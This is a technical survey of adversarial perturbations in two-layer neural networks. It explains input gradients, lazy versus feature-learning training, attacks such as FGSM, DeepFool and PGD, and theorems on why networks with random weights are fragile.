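# Adversarial perturbations of two-layer neural networks and the feature directions learned by gradient descent

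## Two-layer networks, small perturbations and what counts as a direction

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a trained classifier's input that alters the label it assigns. For example, adding a specific pattern too faint for a person to notice may make an image classifier label a photograph an ostrich when it had labelled the original correctly. Much of the theory concerns two-layer networks, which have a single layer of hidden neurons between input and output and are simple enough to analyze exactly. In such a network, the most damaging small change is, to a good approximation, a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the neurons active at that input. These vectors start at random values and change during training, so the sum could point in a direction left over from the random start or in one learned from the data.

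In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial perturbations in deep networks. They searched numerically for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and they found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they tried. They described the resulting inputs as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image would almost never hit.

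A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler account that attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Take a linear score w·x with d input coordinates, and move every coordinate by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by ε times d times the average size of a weight, so the increase grows with d even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. They argued that common networks are close enough to linear for small shifts to add up in the same way. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that shifts every coordinate by ε according to the sign of the gradient of the loss. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, a shift of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 made one network misclassify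 89.4% of the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a shift of 0.1 gave another network an error rate of 87.15%.

The linear account is not literally true. Many networks are piecewise linear functions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces, with more nonlinearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. But the slope can change very little overall even across many pieces. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens in wide two-layer networks with random weights, where the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than the input vector. This approximate linearity is enough for a one-step attack to work.

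There is less support for the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched, for each, for mutually perpendicular directions along which the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) is as close as possible. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly over the first fifty directions, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them too. The networks were deep and the sample of images was small, but the result suggests that it is misleading to speak of "the" adversarial direction, because the steepest direction is only one of many short routes across the boundary.

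### The network and its training

A two-layer network takes an input x with d coordinates and computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

The width m is the number of hidden neurons. Each neuron has a weight vector wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The activation function s is most often the ReLU, s(z) = max(0, z). With the ReLU, a neuron contributes to f(x) only when wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive, in which case it is called active. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class, +1 or −1. Each wⱼ has as many coordinates as the input, so in a network that classifies images, a weight vector is itself a pattern of pixels that one can compare directly with patterns in the data.

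Training uses n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The quantity q = yᵢ f(xᵢ) is positive when the network classifies example i correctly. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)) and the exponential loss is e^(−q); both approach zero as q grows but never reach it. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step against the gradient of the average loss. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, which is described by a differential equation. Some analyses train both layers, while others, such as *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), fix the aⱼ and train only the hidden neurons.

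Training updates the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the input using the gradient of the output with respect to the input, called the input gradient.

A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training examples. Each neuron has d + 2 adjustable numbers, so a network of width 1,000 on MNIST, where d = 784, already has 786,000 of them for 60,000 training images. Many settings of the weights then classify every training example correctly, but some may be more vulnerable to small perturbations than others. Gradient descent's tendency to reach certain settings rather than others is called its implicit bias, and much of the theory studies it.

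### How small is small

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which x + δ is an adversarial example if the network misclassifies it and the size of δ is at most some radius ε. Whether a perturbation qualifies therefore depends on both the radius and how size is measured. The l2 size is Euclidean length, and the l-infinity size is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation with a small l-infinity size can still have a large Euclidean length. For example, a shift of 0.25 in each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 7, while the shortest perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST, at about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square), have a length of about 1.7.

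The direction of steepest change also depends on how the perturbation's size is measured. Under an l2 limit it lies along the input gradient, while under an l-infinity limit it depends only on the signs of the gradient's coordinates. Questions about direction are therefore simpler in l2, and most of the theorems use it.

The theorems also use two conventions for the length of the input. Bubeck and colleagues take inputs of length √d, which is what coordinates of ordinary size give. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, take inputs of length 1 and make the starting weight vectors √d times longer to compensate. In both cases wⱼ·x is a random number of ordinary size. The output adds up m such contributions with random signs and divides by √m, which again gives an ordinary number. The input gradient is a similar sum of weight vectors, so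 it is as long as a typical weight vector. ("Order 1" below means a size that does not grow or shrink with d.)

| For a network with random weights | Inputs of length √d | Inputs of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convention of | Bubeck and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| Length of a weight vector | about 1 | about √d |
| Size of the output | order 1 | order 1 |
| Length of the input gradient | order 1 | order √d |
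| Perturbation that flips the sign | order 1 | order 1/√d |
| The same, relative to the input | order 1/√d | order 1/√d |

A perturbation "of constant size" in one paper can thus be the same as one "of size 1/√d" in another. The last row gives the form in which results can be compared. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) already states its result in this form. For random convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d is enough, and that is essentially the shortest possible.

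Work on trained networks often uses a looser standard for what counts as small. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, point out that two inputs of length √d are never more than about √d apart, up to a constant. A perturbation of that order can therefore always turn an input of one class into an input of the other, which limits how robust any network can be. They count a perturbation as small if its length becomes negligible relative to √d as d grows, and one of their examples has length of roughly d^(1/4). With d = 10,000 and constants ignored, the input has length 100, this perturbation has length 10, and the one in the table has length 1, though both perturbations are called small.

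### Feature directions

A feature direction is a direction in input space that carries information about the label. The simplest example is a mixture of clusters. Li and colleagues use k mutually perpendicular cluster centres, each of length √d, and give each cluster a label. They generate an example by picking a cluster at random, adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every coordinate of its centre, and keeping its label. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, use almost the same data, but their centres need only be nearly perpendicular.

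The noise vector is about as long as the centre itself, so an individual example lies far from its centre. But the noise spreads over all d dimensions and contributes only about one unit along any particular direction, while the centre's whole length lies along its own direction. With d = 784, projecting an example onto the direction of its own centre gives about 28, give or take 1, compared with about 0, give or take 1, for any other centre. Each centre's direction is therefore an almost perfect detector of its cluster, and a weight vector that points along it has learned a feature. A weight vector can also point along a sum of several centres and respond to all of them.

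In other models, which have no clusters, the label or numerical target depends on the input only through its projections onto a few hidden directions. These are the feature directions.

### Lazy training and feature-learning training

Scale determines whether gradient descent turns the weight vectors towards such directions. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term lazy training for the case in which a model behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. In Wang and colleagues' version for two-layer networks, every weight vector ends within C/√m of where it began, for some constant C, which is a tiny distance compared with its starting length of √d.

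Such a network can learn even though its individual weight vectors hardly move, because the small shifts of its m neurons can all push the output the same way. With inputs of length 1, each shift changes its neuron's response by up to C/√m. These m changes can add up to C√m, and dividing by √m gives a change in the output of up to C, which is enough to fit labels.

This linearity is in the weights, unlike the linearity in the input that Goodfellow and colleagues discuss. A lazily trained network can still be a highly nonlinear function of x.

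*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a clear demonstration of the difference by Chizat and colleagues. A network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons on two-dimensional inputs. Only a constant multiplying the network's output varies. When the constant is 0.1, the weight vectors grow and gather around the three teacher directions. When it is 30, the loss also falls, but the weight vectors stay almost exactly where they started. Large starting weights have the same effect as a large multiplier. In very wide networks, whether the weights move still depends on how the output is scaled. Dividing it by √m, where m is the number of neurons, leads to lazy training, while dividing it by m forces the weights to move.

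*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses that there is a continuum between the two extremes, so real networks need not be at either one. They are probably not at the lazy extreme, since Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks of the kind used in practice performed worse when pushed into lazy training.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as feature learning. Simon and colleagues report that researchers agree only that, at minimum, the hidden neurons' responses to a given input must change during training. This criterion is too weak for a question about directions, since responses can change without any weight vector turning towards a direction in the data. For adversarial directions, feature-learning training means training in which the hidden weight vectors move far enough to turn towards directions present in the data.

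### Two senses of "not random"

Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations "non-random" and also wrote that the perturbations were "not a random artifact of learning". These are separate claims, but the literature conflates them.

An adversarial perturbation does far more damage than a random change of the same length. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise of 1 per pixel, about sixteen times stronger, made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of the images correctly classified.

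We can learn almost nothing about what a network has learned from the fact that a step along its input gradient changes the output more than a random step of the same length. Let g be the input gradient at some point and take a short step of length r. Along g, the output rises by r‖g‖. Along a random direction, it typically changes by only r‖g‖/√d, because a random direction spreads its length evenly over d dimensions, only one of which lies along g. The ratio is √d for any smooth function with a nonzero gradient, regardless of the data or training.

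For steps long enough to change the class, the boundary must also be fairly flat. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary's curvature is limited, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times longer than the worst-case one to change the class. For the ImageNet photographs they used, √d is about 400. They also proved an intermediate result for the worst perturbation within a random subspace. If the subspace has a hundredth of the full dimension, this perturbation should be ten times longer than the unrestricted one. The average lengths measured on four image classifiers were within about 10% of the predictions.

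The other claim is that the direction comes from the data and not from the random starting weights. An untrained network satisfies the claim about effect but not this one. Its input gradient is a sum of random vectors, so the gradient's direction does not come from the data, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that a short step along it flips the output.

Szegedy and colleagues' evidence on the origin of adversarial perturbations was that they carry over between networks. When images perturbed to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons were fed to one with two layers of 100, the second network misclassified 20.3% of them. Stronger Gaussian noise caused it no errors. In the opposite direction, the error rate was only 6.6%, and noise again caused no errors. Something in the perturbations must be common to both networks. It is hard to tell how much from these numbers, because each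 perturbation was only just long enough to fool the network it was made for, and a network with a slightly different boundary could still classify the image correctly.

Comparing directions is a cleaner test. Two independent random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. The usual Gaussian initialization favours no direction over any other. So if two fully connected two-layer networks start from independent random weights, train on the same data, and end with input gradients much better aligned than random directions, the shared component must come from the data.

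Even a perturbation built from the training examples need not be a feature direction. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere, without clusters, and their labels may follow no rule. In that case, the perturbation carries no information about the label of a new input.

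## The steepest-ascent perturbation as a normalised sum of neuron gradients

The most damaging small perturbation of a two-layer network follows from the chain rule and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The derivation holds for any weights, random or trained, so training affects the perturbation only by changing the weights.

### The formula

Start with a single hidden neuron, whose output is s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). By the chain rule, the derivative of this output with respect to x is the vector s′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼ, where s′ is the derivative of the activation function. This vector is the neuron gradient. For a ReLU, s′ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, so the neuron gradient is either the weight vector itself or zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and its input gradient is therefore the same weighted sum of neuron gradients:

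g(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼ.

The biases add no vectors of their own to this sum, but they help to determine which neurons are active.

For a small perturbation δ, the output changes by about g(x)·δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that g·δ is at most ‖g‖ times ‖δ‖, with equality only when δ points along g. Among all perturbations of Euclidean length e, the one that raises the output most is therefore

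δ = e g(x)/‖g(x)‖,

which is the steepest-ascent perturbation. Its negative lowers the output most.

Each unit of length along this direction changes the output by ‖g(x)‖, so the sign should change after a step of length |f(x)|/‖g(x)‖. This first-order distance to the decision boundary estimates the robust radius, the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The estimate is exact if f is a linear function plus a constant. The attack in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), described below, uses this estimate.

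In a ReLU network without biases, each active neuron outputs wⱼ·x, so f(x) equals g(x)·x exactly. Dividing |f(x)| by ‖g‖ gives the first-order distance, and dividing again by ‖x‖ gives that distance as a fraction of the input's length. This fraction is the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g, so the network is fragile at x if its input gradient is almost perpendicular to x. When g is unrelated to x, the cosine is about 1/√d, which is the relative size given earlier for networks with random weights.

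Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the same argument as for a linear score gives δ = ε sign(g). To first order, this raises the output by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. The first-order distance is therefore |f(x)|/‖g‖₁.

Many attacks use the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of f. With two classes, both gradients lie along the same line. The loss is a decreasing function ℓ of q = y f(x), so its gradient with respect to x is ℓ′(q) y g(x), a scalar multiple of g(x). Normalising removes the scalar's magnitude but keeps its sign, −y, so raising the loss means lowering f when the label is +1 and raising f when the label is −1. With three or more classes, the loss gradient combines the gradients of several outputs, and its direction depends on the probabilities the network assigns to the classes.

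Even with two classes, numerical rounding can leave an attack that uses the loss with no gradient to follow, although g itself may be large. For the logistic loss, |ℓ′(q)| is 1/(1 + e^q), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once q exceeds about 100.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression, where f is linear. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25. The perturbation was the sign pattern of the learned weights, yet they found that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A perturbation's appearance is therefore poor evidence of its origin, since one that comes from the data can still look like noise.

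### Random directions

A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with g, so a random step must be about √d times as long as the steepest one to reach the same boundary. Individual directions vary widely, because in high dimensions the cosine is distributed approximately as a standard normal variable divided by √d. If the attacker may move either way along the random line, half of all lines need a step more than about 1.5√d times as long as the steepest one, and one in ten needs a step more than 8√d times as long. Step lengths vary much less in random subspaces. Fawzi and colleagues proved the affine case using the fact that the steepest direction within a subspace is the projection of g onto it. The ratio of this step's length to that of the steepest step overall is ‖g‖ divided by the length of the projection, which varies little once the subspace has a few hundred dimensions.

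For a curved boundary, the comparison holds only if the boundary's radius of curvature, R, is very large relative to r, the shortest distance to the boundary. A random step of length r√d runs almost parallel to the boundary, which bends by about d r²/(2R) over that length. This bend is negligible compared with r only if R is much larger than d r/2. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires R to be at least 5d times r, or nearly 4,000 times r for a 784-pixel image. Their measurements used subspaces with at least a hundredth of the full dimension, for which the requirement falls to about 500 times r. The measurements therefore support the scaling better for such subspaces than for single random directions.

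Alignment with the gradient also matters to attackers who see only the predicted label and so cannot compute g. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) proves that if the boundary is locally flat, the distance to it along a direction falls steadily as that direction's alignment with the gradient rises. A random starting direction has zero alignment on average, so the paper's attack starts from a direction chosen to have positive expected alignment.

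### Splitting the gradient into an initial part and a learned part

Gradient descent changes a weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs to it. Suppose that the output weights are fixed and that each step has learning rate η. The derivative of the loss on example i with respect to wⱼ is ℓ′(qᵢ) yᵢ aⱼ s′(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) xᵢ. Since ℓ′ is negative, a step against the average gradient is

wⱼ ← wⱼ + (η/n) Σᵢ |ℓ′(qᵢ)| yᵢ aⱼ s′(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) xᵢ.

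Examples that the network classifies confidently have a small |ℓ′(qᵢ)| and contribute little to neuron j's update. With a ReLU, examples on which the neuron is inactive contribute nothing. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) gives the update for networks without a nonlinear activation, where every input contributes in proportion to the network's error on it.

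Let uⱼ be the sum of all the updates to neuron j, so that its final weight vector is its starting vector wⱼ(0) plus uⱼ. Putting this into the formula for the input gradient gives

g(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s′ⱼ wⱼ(0) + Σⱼ aⱼ s′ⱼ uⱼ,

where s′ⱼ is the derivative for neuron j at x at the end of training. The first sum is the initial part. The second is the learned part, and it lies in the span of the training inputs, meaning the set of all their weighted sums.

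Unlike the initial part, the learned part contains the square of each output weight, because each uⱼ has a factor aⱼ and the formula for g multiplies it by aⱼ again. Since aⱼ² is never negative, the signs of the output weights do not cause the neurons' contributions to cancel. For any activation function that never decreases, the learned part is a sum of training inputs multiplied by their labels, Σᵢ cᵢ(x) yᵢ xᵢ, with every cᵢ(x) at least zero. With a ReLU, the coefficient of example i grows at each step in proportion to |ℓ′(qᵢ)| and to the sum of aⱼ² over the neurons that are active both on xᵢ at that step and on x after training. Theorems about the end of training give a similar sum for the weights themselves, with no initial part.

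The direction of g depends on which part is longer. For example, suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, with output weights of +1 or −1 and starting vectors of length 1 in independent random directions, and 500 of the neurons are active at x. In high dimensions the starting vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the sum over the 500 active neurons has a length of about √500, or 22. If training shifts every neuron by 0.1, with all the products aⱼuⱼ pointing the same way, the lengths of the shifts add directly and give a learned part of length 50, which accounts for about 83% of the squared length of g. Each weight vector still looks almost entirely random, because the shift supplies only 1% of its squared length. The two parts are equally long when the shift is about 0.045, or 1/√500.

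Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, give an exact formula in which the same effect appears. For Gaussian inputs and no biases, the average of ‖g‖² is

Σⱼₖ aⱼ aₖ (wⱼ·wₖ) E[s′(wⱼ·x) s′(wₖ·x)],

where j and k both run over all neurons and E is the average over inputs. With a ReLU, this average is the probability that both neurons are active. The m terms with j = k are never negative. The roughly m² other terms tend to cancel when the weight vectors are random and independent, but they add up when the vectors aⱼwⱼ share a direction. A small common shift can therefore outweigh much larger random vectors.

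The shifts do not get that large in lazy training, where the initial part is longer than the learned part by a factor of order √d. Starting with small weights favours the learned part instead. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) analyses a ReLU network that learns a linear function from small starting weights, and shows that a multiple of the function's direction dominates the early updates. The component of a weight vector along that direction then grows much faster than the rest. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, also favours the learned part, because the starting vectors fade exponentially while training keeps adding new updates.

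Lying in the span of the data is a weak restriction by itself, because the span may be the whole input space when there are more training examples than input dimensions. MNIST is a partial exception, since some edge pixels are black in every training image. The weights on these pixels never receive a gradient update, so without weight decay they keep their random initial values.

In practice the updates usually occupy far fewer directions than the span allows. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) shows that the gradient of the hidden weights, written as a matrix with one row per neuron, is generally well approximated by a matrix of rank two, so all the neurons' updates at a step lie close to a single plane. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the weight matrix after the first gradient step is approximately a rank-one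 signal plus noise that vanishes as the network grows.

The initial part can differ from the input gradient of the untrained network, because training may have switched some neurons on or off at x. In their proof, Wang and colleagues put the shifts in the weight vectors in one term and the starting vectors of the switched neurons in another. In lazy training, only about √m of the m neurons can switch at a given input, so the second term is small. Feature-learning training has no such limit, so the data can influence the initial part by determining which random vectors remain in the sum.

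Training the output weights makes the split still harder to interpret. In the random features model, which Dohmatob and Bietti also study, gradient descent trains only the output weights and leaves the hidden weights at their random values. Every uⱼ is then zero, but the trained aⱼ can weight the random vectors so that their sum, the gradient, points in a useful direction rather than a random one. The split clearly identifies where the gradient's direction comes from only when the output weights are fixed or change little.

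The individual neurons also cannot be recovered from the sum. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that if the target function depends on a single direction, every network that fits it exactly has input gradients only along that direction, even when its individual weight vectors point elsewhere. An input gradient along a feature direction therefore shows that the network as a whole responds to the feature, but not that any one neuron has learned it.

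### An example with four coordinates

The table gives the weights of three ReLU neurons without biases, and their responses to the input x = (1, 0.2, 0, 0) before and after the step given by the first-order formula. In this example, every training input is zero in the last two coordinates, so the weights there are left over from random initialisation.

| Neuron | Output weight | Weight vector | wⱼ·x before the step | wⱼ·x after the step |
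|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | (2, 0, 0.1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | +1 | (1, 1, 0, −0.1) | 1.2 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −1 | (−0.5, 2, 0.1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.26 |

At x, neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is off, so the output is 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2. The input gradient is the sum of the first two weight vectors, g = (3, 1, 0.1, −0.1), with length 3.165. The first two coordinates account for 99.8% of its squared length, so the steepest-ascent perturbation lies almost entirely in the plane of the data.

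The l-infinity perturbation instead has direction sign(g) = (1, 1, 1, −1), with half of its squared length in the two coordinates that carry no data. Taking signs gives the smallest component left over from the random initialisation as much weight as the largest learned component, so a perturbation from the fast gradient sign method may look much more random than the gradient that produced it.

The first-order distance to the boundary is 3.2/3.165, or 1.01. After a step of that length against g, the linear formula gives an output of 0, but the true output is 0.08. The whole error comes from neuron 2, which switches off after a length of 0.95. Beyond that point its true contribution stays at zero, while the formula continues to lower it, to −0.08.

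The first-order formula is exact for a ReLU network as long as no neuron switches along the way. When neuron j switches, the gradient jumps by aⱼwⱼ. Bubeck and colleagues prove, for smooth activations as well, that the relative error in the predicted change of the output is at most the largest relative change of the gradient within the length of the step. The gradient may barely move in a wide network even if many neurons switch, because each contributes little, whereas a single switch matters in a network of three neurons.

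After the step in this example, only neuron 1 is active. A second step of length 0.04 along its weight vector removes the remaining 0.08 and brings the output to zero, but it also leaves all three neurons off. The gradient is then zero, so no further gradient step can make the output negative. Only neuron 3 can do that, and the steps have moved the input away from the region where it is active.

A shorter perturbation also reaches the true boundary. Where all three neurons are active, the gradient is (3.5, −1, 0, −0.1), and a step of length 0.906 from x against this gradient is enough. This step is 34 degrees away from the steepest-descent direction at x, and it raises the second coordinate, which steepest descent at x would lower. An attack can nearly find this perturbation by first moving the input slightly, to (1, 0.3, 0, 0), which switches neuron 3 on. A single gradient step from there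 reaches the boundary at a total distance of 0.911 from x.

The example exaggerates how badly the formula fails. The gradient there is almost parallel to x, so the perturbation has to remove nearly the whole input before the sign changes, and many neurons will switch on or off over that distance. In a network with hundreds of input dimensions and a gradient nearly perpendicular to x, the step is a small fraction of the input's length.

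### One step or several

A multi-step attack recomputes the gradient as it moves. DeepFool uses this approach to look for the shortest perturbation. It moves the input to where the current linear approximation equals zero, recomputes g there, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 500 and 150 neurons. The perturbations averaged 11% of the input's length, compared with 39% for the fast gradient sign method. Not all of this gap comes from taking several steps. The fast gradient sign method also used only the gradient's signs, which is inefficient for Euclidean length, and a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

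Even DeepFool may miss the shortest perturbation. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the perturbation must be parallel to the gradient at the point where it reaches the boundary, but not necessarily to the gradient at the starting point. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) measured the angle between DeepFool's perturbations and the gradient at the boundary, and found that they often aren't parallel. In the four-coordinate example, the shortest perturbation ends in the region where neuron 3 is active and is parallel to the gradient there.

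Projected gradient descent is the standard multi-step attack for a fixed limit on perturbation size. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start it at a random point within the allowed distance of the input. They then take small steps along the sign of the loss gradient, moving the result back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. They often repeat the attack from several random points and keep the worst result. As the example shows, a different starting point can switch on a neuron that does not contribute to the gradient at the original input.

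The effect of extra steps depends on the network. An ordinary MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% after a single step with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, so further steps could add little. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples to make them resistant. Their resistant MNIST network kept 95.6% accuracy against one step, but 89.3% against 100 steps repeated from 20 random starts. Their resistant CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy against one step and 45.8% against 20. Resistance to one step is thus weak evidence of robustness. Testing with more steps is more accurate but takes more computation, since each step requires another gradient. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) estimates that training against a K-step attack takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training.

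With two classes and a ReLU network, all the benefit of extra steps comes from neurons that switch. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (Cheng, Xin and colleagues, 2022) derives the perturbation that many tiny steps produce when no neuron switches. The perturbation is a sum over the eigenvectors of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input. The gradient's component along each eigenvector is multiplied by (e^(βλ) − 1)/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue and β is the total strength of the attack. When β is small, every factor is about β, so the perturbation is nearly parallel to the gradient. As β grows, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue dominates. With two classes, however, the Hessian is ℓ″(q)ggᵀ, so g is the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and the perturbation's direction never changes. The direction can change without any switching only when there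 are three or more classes.

In trained networks, perturbations do move away from the initial gradient as they grow. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured the cosine between adversarial perturbations and the input direction to which a network's outputs are jointly most sensitive. For a single output, that direction is g. Over 2,000 test images, the cosine fell as the perturbation grew, regardless of the training method. Mądry and colleagues found that some perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Attacks from different random starts produced perturbations at nearly right angles to one another, with similar losses.

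Testing random directions can overestimate how straight these paths are. A common measure, GradAlign, compares the loss gradient at an input with the gradient after a random shift. *SORA* (2026) compares GradAlign with a measure taken along the gradient itself and finds that GradAlign often gives the higher alignment, because the loss curves more in adversarial directions than in random ones. A steady gradient also does not imply a robust network. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded gradients along 20-step attacks on small convolutional networks that classify images of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had similar gradient alignment along the attack but substantially different accuracy under it. This can happen because the first-order distance depends on the sizes of f and g, while alignment depends only on the direction of g.

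Because of these departures, only some perturbations are evidence about g(x). A limit of 0.3 on each of 784 pixels allows a Euclidean length of 8.4, and a random starting point alone is typically almost 5 away from the image. The final perturbation's direction then depends heavily on the starting point and on the neurons that switched on or off along the way. Mądry and colleagues report that, for small limits, the loss is often linear enough for one step to find nearly the same adversarial example as many steps. In that range, the perturbation's direction reliably indicates the direction of the sum of neuron gradients at x. For larger perturbations, one has to compute g directly.

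## Theorems about random and barely trained networks: the direction comes from the starting weights

Theorems proved since 2020 show that a short step along the input gradient flips the output of almost every untrained network, even though this gradient contains no information about any data. Later theorems give similar results for networks whose weights have barely moved, and for components of the weights that training never changes.

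### Why random networks are fragile

Most of the proofs share an argument, which is simplest for inputs of length 1. A random network's output is then of order 1, while its input gradient has length of order √d. For a ReLU network with output weights of ±1, where about half of the neurons are active at any input, this length is about √(d/2). By the first-order formula, a step of order 1/√d should therefore change the output's sign.

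The formula holds only if the gradient doesn't change substantially along the way. Such a short step switches few neurons on or off, because a neuron switches only if its response was already close to zero. With d = 1,000, a step of length 1/√d in a fixed direction switches about 1% of the neurons. Their weight vectors add up with random signs and partly cancel, so the gradient changes by about 14% of its length. With d = 100,000, the change is about 4.5%.

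This calculation is not yet a proof, because an attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient for all short steps at once. They check a fine grid of possible steps, then show that the gradient changes little between neighbouring grid points. A wider network needs a finer grid, which is why their theorems have an upper limit on the width.

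### From narrow networks to any width

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind for Euclidean distance. They allow several layers, but each must be much narrower than the one before, so a two-layer network must have far fewer neurons (m) than input dimensions (d). Their attack follows the gradient in many tiny steps, so the proof requires the gradient to stay long but allows its direction to change. When m is much smaller than d, the random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the gradient, which is a weighted sum of them, cannot cancel. Its length stays above a minimum everywhere near the input, and following it must eventually change the sign of the network's output.

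The result holds for any distribution of inputs, so the fragility comes from the network rather than the difficulty of the classification problem, and it appears even where another classifier would be robust. Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks, which their theorem does not cover. They trained networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with every image rescaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 test cases, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the image.

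They conjectured that the layers need not shrink. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks and showed that a single gradient step is enough. For smooth activations, their result holds for any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For the ReLU, it holds for widths from about (log d)⁶ to exp(d^0.24).

These limits are far from sharp. With d = 784 and all unspecified constants set to 1, the lower limit for the ReLU is about 88,000 neurons and the upper limit about 140, so no width satisfies both. In experiments, the attack worked much more widely than these limits guarantee. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each combination of width and input dimension and tested each network at 100 random inputs. With one hidden layer, a single step flipped the sign every time once d and m both exceeded 50. The same was true of networks with up to six hidden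 layers, although the deeper ones had to be larger before every attack succeeded.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. They require only that the narrowest layer be wider than some power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Some limit on depth is unavoidable because, if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network may compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

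Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and so ruled out the possibility that extremely wide networks are more robust. They follow the output only along the gradient, so they don't need a grid of all possible steps. Their theorem covers almost any continuous activation whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. The relative size of the perturbation is 1/√d times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. This factor must grow for the probability of success to approach 1, because a random network's output is occasionally large.

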